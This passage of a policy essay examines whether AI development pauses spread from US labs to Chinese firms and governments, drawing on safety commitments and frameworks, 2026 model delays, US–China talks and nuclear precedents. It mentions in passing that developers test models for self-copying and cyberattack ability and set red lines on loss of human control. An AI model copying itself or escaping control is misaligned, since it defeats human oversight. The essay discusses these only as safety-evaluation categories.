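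Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, called the pauses a good first step but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not only ad hoc decisions to slow down. Predictability also affects whether restraint can spread. OpenAI said on 7 August that it was pausing some work, but it announced its two-week training pause after the fact, and Anthropic described its first pause in the past tense too. A rival that wanted to pause at the same time would therefore have had little information to act on.

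Anthropic announced its delay while it was under way and said it would last until at least January, so competitors have time to match it. OpenAI responded within hours with an essay by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards and changing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They did not announce a delay at OpenAI.

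## Whether the practice reached Chinese companies

Chinese AI developers compete with American ones for customers and for the technical lead, but they answer to a different government. Their conduct is therefore the closest company evidence on whether restraint spreads between states. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could behave alike because they are subject to the same laws, hire from the same pool or have employees with similar worries. Few of these conditions apply to a developer in China, so if it copied an American safeguard, or slowed down because an American company had, that would be strong evidence that restraint can spread between countries.

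American companies also make their restraint depend on China. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. But both wanted companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time and on terms everyone could verify.

### Three signatures and no frameworks

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the May 2024 summit. Only Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, signed there. MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, days before the deadline for publishing a framework, which none of the three met. METR still listed all three without a framework in December 2025, and Zhu's count of published frameworks in September 2026 included no Chinese company.

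One record conflicts with the others. In a late-2025 table on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, the Future of Life Institute marked Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. METR found no such document, and the institute wrote in July 2026 that Z.ai had none. The table relied partly on companies' survey answers, so Z.ai may have described an internal policy.

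Z.ai had also told the Future of Life Institute by December 2025 that it was developing a plan for existential risks (dangers to humanity's survival). Seven months later, the institute's experts gave it an F in that category and described its habit of leaving such questions to the government as "complete passivity". They gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− for safety frameworks, although neither had published one. The institute attributes those ratings largely to Chinese regulation.

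All three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments are among the eight of twenty signatories that have no framework. If nationality made no difference, the chance of this would be only about 5%. Three companies are a very small sample, though, and they may have thought their models were not advanced enough for the commitments to apply. But Cohere and G42 could have reasoned the same way, and they still published frameworks.

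### What the Chinese industry promised instead

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed their own set of promises, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance takes guidance from China's industry ministry, and a think tank under the same ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced the commitments. The signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Z.ai, MiniMax, 01.AI and a subsidiary of ByteDance. The original list does not include Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

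The table compares the promises with those made at Seoul.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Before a release or update, including simulated attacks by experts |
| Limits on risk | Thresholds for severe risks, with specific examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", without a definition |
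| Inadequate safeguards | No development or deployment | No rule |
| Responsibility | People and money for the work | A designated leader and specialised teams |
| Public information | A safety framework by the Paris summit | Safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks, with no deadline |
| Open-source models | No specific promise | Appropriate safety measures |
| Data | No detailed promises | Protection against poisoned training data, and access controls for users' data |

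The "baselines" are the closest thing in the Chinese commitments to a capability threshold, but the signatories didn't agree on which dangers the baselines should cover or what a company must do when a model exceeds one. A company could therefore keep every commitment and still release a model it believed to be dangerous, as long as it had tested the model and described the risks.

Singer concludes from the similar, and sometimes identical, wording that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. The wording is good evidence of copying, but there is less evidence that American companies influenced the Chinese commitments. The Chinese companies left out the rules on thresholds and stopping, which were the part of the Seoul text that drew on the frameworks of Anthropic and its rivals. They kept more general practices, such as testing models with simulated attacks and being open about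 their limits. The summit is therefore a better explanation for the Chinese commitments than Anthropic's example.

Singer suggests that Chinese leaders may have found red lines too restrictive when they wanted to show support for AI. The government had cracked down on technology companies during the pandemic and was still worried about the economic effects.

Domestic politics also gave the companies a reason to sign. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance wrote recommendations and a joint pledge that became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that remembered this would expect the 2024 promises to be followed by regulation too, and want to be on good terms with the ministry. Foreign opinion also mattered, since the signatories called self-discipline "key to earning the trust of the global community".

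The companies updated the commitments in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that five more companies signed. The new text calls for closer assessment of how people could abuse AI "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. They also cite a report that DeepSeek had tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek didn't publish the results, so outsiders can't tell what it would have done if a model had failed.

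### Frameworks from institutes and standards from the state

The closest Chinese equivalent to Anthropic's RSP comes from a research institute. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has government support and trains its own models, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Like the American frameworks, it consists largely of if-then rules. When a model approaches a "yellow line", its developer should add protections and oversight before proceeding. When it crosses a "red line", the developer may have to restrict further development or release. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. Others concern cyberattacks and loss of human control.

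AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says Chinese developers and researchers are adapting governance measures "pioneered abroad". The Shanghai framework's structure fits that description, and the framework is the clearest case of the foreign idea reaching China with its thresholds and stopping rules intact. But the laboratory and Concordia wrote it as an example for other developers, and no leading Chinese company is known to have adopted it.

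State bodies have meanwhile issued several rules and standards. Zhang and colleagues describe the main ones.

| Date | Measure | Main contents | Most likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Interim Measures on generative AI (binding) | Registration and a security assessment for services that could influence public opinion | Domestic regulation |
| April 2025 | Basic security requirements for generative AI (recommended standard) | Tests for 31 kinds of risk, including forbidden content and discrimination | Domestic regulation, since it makes the 2023 rules more specific |
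| September 2025 | Updated AI Safety Governance Framework (guidance) | Weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control, among other risks | Domestic policy, perhaps with ideas from international discussions |
| September 2025 | Emergency response guidelines (guidance) | Four levels of severity and plans for responding to incidents | China's existing system for handling disasters |

China's binding rules affect many companies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* counts 302 systems registered by the end of 2024 and compares registration to licensing. Registration gives Chinese officials a stronger power than American regulators had at the time, but they use it mostly to check for political content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. A company can pass these checks without testing whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon.

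Foreign practice does reach the people who write Chinese standards. In November 2025 CAICT evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and found two to be high risk. One of its concerns, how often people without expertise could use a model to produce complete attack code, resembles the thresholds in American frameworks. Its report cites risk assessments by Britain, the European Union and major AI developers. In September 2024, three months before the first draft of the emergency guidelines appeared, several Chinese experts signed an international statement calling on governments to prepare for AI emergencies.

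Observers disagree about how much this has changed companies' priorities. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives separate accounts of that July's World AI Conference. Alvin Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, already consider the rules burdensome, and rarely make loss of control a priority. Paul Triolo saw more change, citing a growing network of institutes able to test advanced models and a speech in which President Xi Jinping stressed safety.

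Their accounts are compatible, because Triolo's evidence comes mainly from the government and the institutes. Triolo also sees little public sign that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve the model. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to close this gap by requiring tests for catastrophic risks and frameworks with thresholds. If regulators agree, Chinese companies could adopt something close to Anthropic's policy without choosing to follow Anthropic.

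### What delayed Chinese models in autumn 2026

There is no good evidence that any Chinese developer slowed or delayed a model for safety reasons in the autumn of 2026. At least one flagship model was late, but for other reasons.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but delayed it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter, attributes the delay partly to better defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on answers from a more capable one. OpenAI and Anthropic had been making distillation harder. Z.ai still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model about a quarter of GLM-5.5's planned size.

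American chip policy threatened to delay GLM-5.5 further, into 2027. Chinese companies had been using American chips without importing them, by renting them in other countries' data centres. A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November restricts this. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send American chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

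Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. The Business Times reports that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Kimi K4 would then arrive in mid-2027. This was a forecast, and Moonshot had not announced a pause.

Claims that DeepSeek put a model on hold are weaker. Hsiao (2026), in *DeepSeek reportedly pauses second funding round amid market and geopolitical scrutiny*, describes a July pause in fundraising, not in work on a model. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek among companies with stalled flagship models, and attributes the delays to chip curbs and defences against distillation. Even if that is right, DeepSeek wasn't choosing restraint. DeepSeek (2026) launched V4.1-Flash on 10 September and told customers that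 V4.1-Pro would follow. A gap between the two releases wouldn't by itself show that the company had paused.

A Chinese state newspaper and a government adviser on AI rejected the American calls to slow down. The newspaper, Global Times, accused the American companies of trying to protect their dominance of the market (*GT Economic Investigates*, 2026). The adviser, Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory in Shenzhen, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026). Neither Gao nor the newspaper speaks for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, whose leaders may think differently.

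Amodei had given Chinese companies a reason to distrust his proposal. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, notes that in the same essay Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips from China and to crack down on remote access to data centres. A Chinese developer that slowed down in response would have been matching the slowdown of a rival that wanted to cut off its computing power.

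The autumn was also a limited test, because OpenAI's pauses lasted only weeks and Anthropic had announced its longer delay just days before the Hong Kong forum. A company that is behind has more to gain from carrying on while the leaders stop. A Chinese company could also have held back a model without saying so, perhaps on official orders. Graylin notes reports from July that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, including unreleased ones. Such limits could look like restraint to observers abroad while serving quite different aims.

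Z.ai's trouble with distillation suggests another way a leader's pause could slow its rivals. A company that learns from American models has less to learn if the next one arrives late, so its progress would slow even if p, the chance that it chooses to follow, stayed the same. An unmatched pause would then do the leader less harm. If this halved the harm, a leader that would otherwise need to be 75% confident of being followed would need to be only 60% confident.

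This effect would probably be small for a delay of a few weeks. Anthropic delayed its next model but kept selling its current ones, so a Chinese developer could keep distilling those until it caught up. Better defences against distillation would also weaken the effect over time, because a rival that can no longer learn from American models must find other ways to advance.

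## How far the evidence applies to bargaining between states

Even if no Chinese developer slowed down because an American one did, restraint might still spread between governments because, unlike developers, they can sign treaties, compel their own companies to obey and threaten each other's trade. People who want AI to advance more slowly disagree about whether the American government should therefore act before China does.

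### Whether the United States should go first

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, wants an American pause as soon as possible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, sets out the group's reasoning:

1. Making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.
2. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States can't slow down for long enough by itself.
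3. It therefore needs a deal with China. Pausing research and development now would buy time and signal that the United States was serious.
4. If talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race whatever happened, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down too.

AI Futures Project has also described what success might look like. In its scenario *AI 2040*, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes a deal that resembles arms control but leaves researchers free to work on aligning and controlling AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries keep advancing, but slowly.

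The argument assumes that Chinese leaders would rather slow down together than race, and that they don't slow down mainly because they doubt American intentions. Under these assumptions, the two states are in an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

The fourth step limits what the United States could lose. If an unmatched pause would harm a country three times as much as a matched one would benefit it, pausing is worthwhile only if the country is more than 75% confident that its rival will follow. If the country can tell within a few months that the rival is carrying on, and resuming then limits the harm to half of the possible gain, the threshold falls to about 33% (0.5/1.5).

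A pause that is easy to abandon is a weak signal of intentions. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in research would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Chinese leaders would learn little about American intentions from delays this short, and a pause long enough to impress them would use up more of the American lead.

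Amodei argues that democracies can slow down by no more than that lead unless China agrees to slow down as well. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he says that Chinese projects would take the safety risks that American companies were avoiding and, even if they came to no harm, could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He wants the American government to seek an agreement with China to slow down while keeping its controls on chip exports.

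The limit applies to the total delay, whether companies slow down a little or a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that the American lead is six months of progress. If American companies halve their speed and Chinese ones don't, the gap closes by half a month every month and disappears after a year. By then, American models are six months behind where they would have been. At three-quarters of full speed, the lead lasts two years, but the total delay is still six months. Unless the American lead is at least as long as the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain, he needs either Chinese cooperation or a way to lengthen the lead.

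His argument assumes that China won't slow down without an agreement, and that somebody can measure the lead. Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, doubts the second assumption. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots, more factories or better cyber defences, and being ahead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other.

Others think the United States' lead is large enough to give it more freedom. *America First*, a newsletter essay, describes the United States as the only country able to produce a frontier model and asks whether it could slow down alone. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the country has room to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Anthropic, in an essay on what the competition might look like in 2028, attributes the advantage to computing power and warns against squandering it.

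Sacks draws the opposite conclusion. Berkowitz reports that he promoted the argument that America's adversaries have no such qualms about safety, so a slowdown would let them catch up. Sacks and Amodei both assume that China wouldn't follow. They differ over whether each month of lead is worth more than the safety gained by giving it up, which Sacks has to assume. His argument is hard to reconcile with his dare to OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, unless he expected them to refuse.

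The company record gives none of these arguments much support. The AI Futures Project's argument would be stronger if one company's pause had led a rival to hold back a comparable model, but accidents explain most of the delays of 2026 better than companies following a rival's example. Evidence that China ignores a serious pause would support Amodei and Sacks, but nobody has yet tried a pause long enough and open enough to inspection to test this.

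Two other proposals don't rely on leading by example. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade. The AI Futures Project faces the same problem, because if both countries stopped where they stood, the United States would stay ahead and China might see the offer as a trap. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, thinks that China has to become frightened of AI itself. Of these views, Smith's best fits the company record, in which accidents were important.

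### How companies and states differ

Government requests and laws did much to spread written policies among companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among companies that a slowdown might be necessary but that none could risk slowing down alone. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted neutral rules that bound everyone at the same time, with a government to check compliance. The United States and China have no government above them to do this. A treaty binds them only if both accept it, and Trump spoke in November against global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). States would therefore adopt the same policy much less readily than the company evidence suggests.

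Applied to states, the evidence from companies also overstates the influence of people who can leave. Amodei's race to the top depends on recruits who pick one company over another and explain why. Few people choose between governments this way. American voters can remove a government they think is reckless, but Chinese citizens can't. Foreign customers might prefer the country with safer models, but a government that regards AI as a military technology is unlikely to give up much to please them. The correction is small, because there was already little evidence that recruits had changed rivals' behaviour.

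Outside checks are harder to assess. METR has staff in Anthropic's offices, and anybody can test a rival's public products, but neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to let the other's experts work inside its most sensitive laboratories. For now, the company evidence overstates what states could verify. But companies haven't managed to verify each other's slowdowns either, and states have tools that companies lack: intelligence services, satellites that can see large data centres, and the legal power to open those data centres to inspectors. American and Soviet inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites in 1988, under a treaty that banned a whole class of missiles. If the two governments agreed to inspections, the company evidence would understate what they could achieve.

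A company that falls behind loses customers and staff and may eventually fail, but a government that falls behind may fear losing a war. Chinese planners have as much reason to worry about American drones as Amodei has to worry about Chinese ones. States would therefore be less willing than the company evidence suggests to match each other's delays when those are long enough to alter the military balance. They may be more willing to match short delays, since a company can lose subscribers within weeks, but a country is unlikely to lose a war because one model arrived six weeks late. As Bauschard points out, military strength also depends on factories, energy, minerals and trained engineers, none of which disappears during a pause.

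Restraint is easier to coordinate between states than between companies because fewer parties have to agree. A single careless company is enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match careful competitors. Between states, two governments matter most. The American government could bind OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the Chinese government could bind DeepSeek and Z.ai. Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on a slower pace, but it doesn't prevent governments from signing a treaty. In this respect, the company evidence understates what is possible between states, at least for a few years. A slowdown lasting a decade would give other countries time to catch up, which is one reason the AI Futures Project wants all the major powers to join.

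A company can easily reverse a step, as Anthropic did when it dropped its general promise to stop. A government would need a law, an order or a system of licences, which takes longer to set up and can take longer to remove. The company evidence therefore overstates how quickly a state would begin to hold back, but may understate how long it would continue. That duration depends on the legal form, since a new president can cancel a predecessor's order in a day. Recent agreements between the United States and China have also been short. At their September summit, the two governments extended their trade truce by only two months.

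Most of these differences make one state less likely to follow another's example. But the small number of parties and governments' powers over their own companies make a negotiated agreement easier. The company record consists mainly of companies setting examples, with few negotiated agreements, so it is a better guide to what a unilateral American pause would achieve than to the prospects of a treaty.

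### Two nuclear precedents

The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing for nearly nineteen months in the 1980s, and the United States did not follow. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, began the halt on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He promised to continue beyond the end of the year if the Americans stopped too, and extended the halt several times even though they did not. Ronald Reagan's administration replied that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy round of tests, that the United States needed tests to develop new warheads and check old ones, and that it couldn't be sure of detecting cheating. The United States carried out more than twenty tests before the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987. The halt may still have had some slower effects. In 1986 the Soviet government let American scientists place earthquake sensors near its main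 test site, and the two governments began formal talks on testing in November 1987.

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its land-based short-range nuclear weapons and remove similar weapons from its ships and attack submarines, and he asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced comparable measures. The two leaders signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. A failed coup in Moscow that August had made both governments worry about who would control thousands of scattered warheads if the Soviet Union broke up. The end of the Cold War in Europe had also removed much of the weapons' purpose. American officials later complained that Russia had not fully kept its side of the bargain, but without inspections nobody could check.

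The next table applies the six conditions to both cases.

| Condition | Test moratorium, 1985–87 | Withdrawals, 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| A government above both sides | None | None |
| Staff or customers who could leave | No clear role | No clear role |
| Outside checks | Disputed, but improving | Almost none |
| Cost of matching | High, because the United States wanted new warheads | Low, because the weapons had lost much of their use |
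| Number of main rivals | Two | Two |
| Ease of reversing the step | Easy, by testing again | Easy for stored warheads, hard for destroyed ones |

Three of the six conditions were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the different results. If outside checks were the explanation, the results would have been reversed, since the two sides matched each other when they could verify less. What each side had to give up to match the other fits the results best. The fear of losing control of the warheads also gave both governments their own reason to act in 1991, much as accidents did for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

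Gorbachev's reply of October 1991 supports this reading. It included a one-year halt to Soviet nuclear tests, much like the one the Soviet Union had offered in 1985. This time the American Congress imposed a halt too, in the autumn of 1992, when the United States had far less need for new warheads than in 1985.

The two cases show that states can follow each other's restraint without a higher authority, and that a long pause may not be enough to bring this about, even when it sets back the state that pauses. They can't establish how often states follow each other, because they were picked for their different outcomes. They also weaken the case that every agreement needs inspection. Inspection matters most when cheating would bring a large advantage. Russia would have gained little by hiding nuclear artillery shells in 1991, but a country could gain a great deal from a secret AI project if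 the technology is as powerful as both Amodei and the AI Futures Project expect.

### What Washington and Beijing did in autumn 2026

The American and Chinese governments took some steps on AI soon after the companies called for a slower pace. Their officials discussed AI alongside trade, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September. President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington began two days later. By the end of the visit, the governments had agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

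The two official announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use almost the same words. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The main difference is that the White House uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "SI" (super intelligence). The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought regular contact between officials could keep problems from escalating.

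The incident channel is often compared to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, but by mid-November neither the U.S. nor China had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A government that wanted to hide an embarrassing incident could decide that it wasn't serious enough to report.

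On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), nothing in the dialogue commits either country to slow down.

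Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. Bessent was more specific afterwards, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI and that no major operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Joe Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement restricts how armed forces use AI but doesn't affect how fast anyone develops it.

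American policy on chips moved in the other direction. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced the new limits on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said these limits would test the improved relationship. Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His remarks would have given Chinese officials no reason to expect an American slowdown.

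Neither government is known to have cited the companies' restraint as a reason for any of this. Frameworks, pauses and embedded evaluators don't appear in the announced terms of the dialogue or the channel. Bessent's stated reasons were shared risks and the danger of a misunderstanding between the two countries. Amodei applauded the incident channel in his November essay.

The four tests for influence lead to a similar conclusion. The September agreement came thirteen days after the companies' statements, so the order of events is consistent with influence. The agreement also covers exchanging test methods and reporting incidents, which companies already do, although governments could have taken the idea of incident reporting from nuclear diplomacy. But neither government gave up anything of value, and the July attack on Hugging Face had given both a separate reason to want warning of the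 next attack. The companies' public alarm may have helped put AI on the agenda. The evidence doesn't show that their pauses changed what either government was willing to accept.

The two governments also chose the same kind of measure that had spread among companies. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen expected them to start with farm trade because AI and chips were more contentious. He thought easy results could build trust. He may be right about trade, but among AI companies, several years of agreement on undemanding measures did not lead to agreement on demanding ones.

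### What negotiators could borrow

A ready-made text is the most useful thing the companies could pass on to negotiators. Existing frameworks helped officials write the Seoul commitments within months, and Chinese companies then reused parts of the Seoul text. American frameworks and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's already cover many of the same dangers, so negotiators could start from the dangers they share instead of arguing about what to include.

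They should expect to lose the strictest parts, as happened when Chinese companies adapted the Seoul text. The incident channel is similar, because it creates a duty to communicate without a public definition of an incident. If the two governments agreed on such a definition at their next meeting, that would be better evidence of progress than another general statement.

States can make conditional promises too, and these may work better between two states than among a dozen companies. An American promise to stop if China stopped would depend on evidence about only one competitor. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's idea of a pause as a collective step that would need effective verification and the participation of both countries. At least some Chinese readers therefore understand that Anthropic's idea was not for one side to stop alone.

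Such a promise is easier to match when it is specific. Bush specified which weapons he was giving up and asked for the same in return, so Gorbachev knew what would count as a match. Google DeepMind's clause on competitors gives rivals nothing definite to match. But a clear condition can help only if both governments want restraint. Gorbachev's 1985 offer was also clear, and the United States still preferred to keep testing nuclear weapons.

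Negotiators could also learn from the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced too late for anyone to join. A government that wanted its rival to match a pause would need to announce beforehand when the pause would start and how long it would last, and explain how outsiders could confirm it.

The evidence about accidents is harder to apply to states. A channel for governments to report incidents to each other might help by making an accident in one country frightening to both. But Meta is not known to have paused even after its own incident, so a warning from Beijing about a Chinese model might have little effect in Washington.

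Other findings shouldn't be applied to states at all. The share of Seoul signatories that have published a framework, 60%, can't be used to estimate the chance that China would match an American pause, because pausing would mean giving up far more than publishing a document does. The pauses of 2026 are also a poor guide, because OpenAI's lasted only weeks, while the AI Futures Project thinks states would have to hold back for years.

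Amodei's view that a leader has more influence on others than a follower does is the idea that applies least to states. He may be right about companies, but between rival states a large lead can be a threat. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, on what might happen if Beijing believed that American companies were close to building human-level AI. Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, or try to disrupt American development, before the advantage became permanent. The further ahead the United States is when it proposes a joint pause, the more China would give up by agreeing to stay where it is. An American government that wanted China to follow might therefore have to offer something to make up for the lead, such as access to chips or a share in the benefits of the most advanced models.
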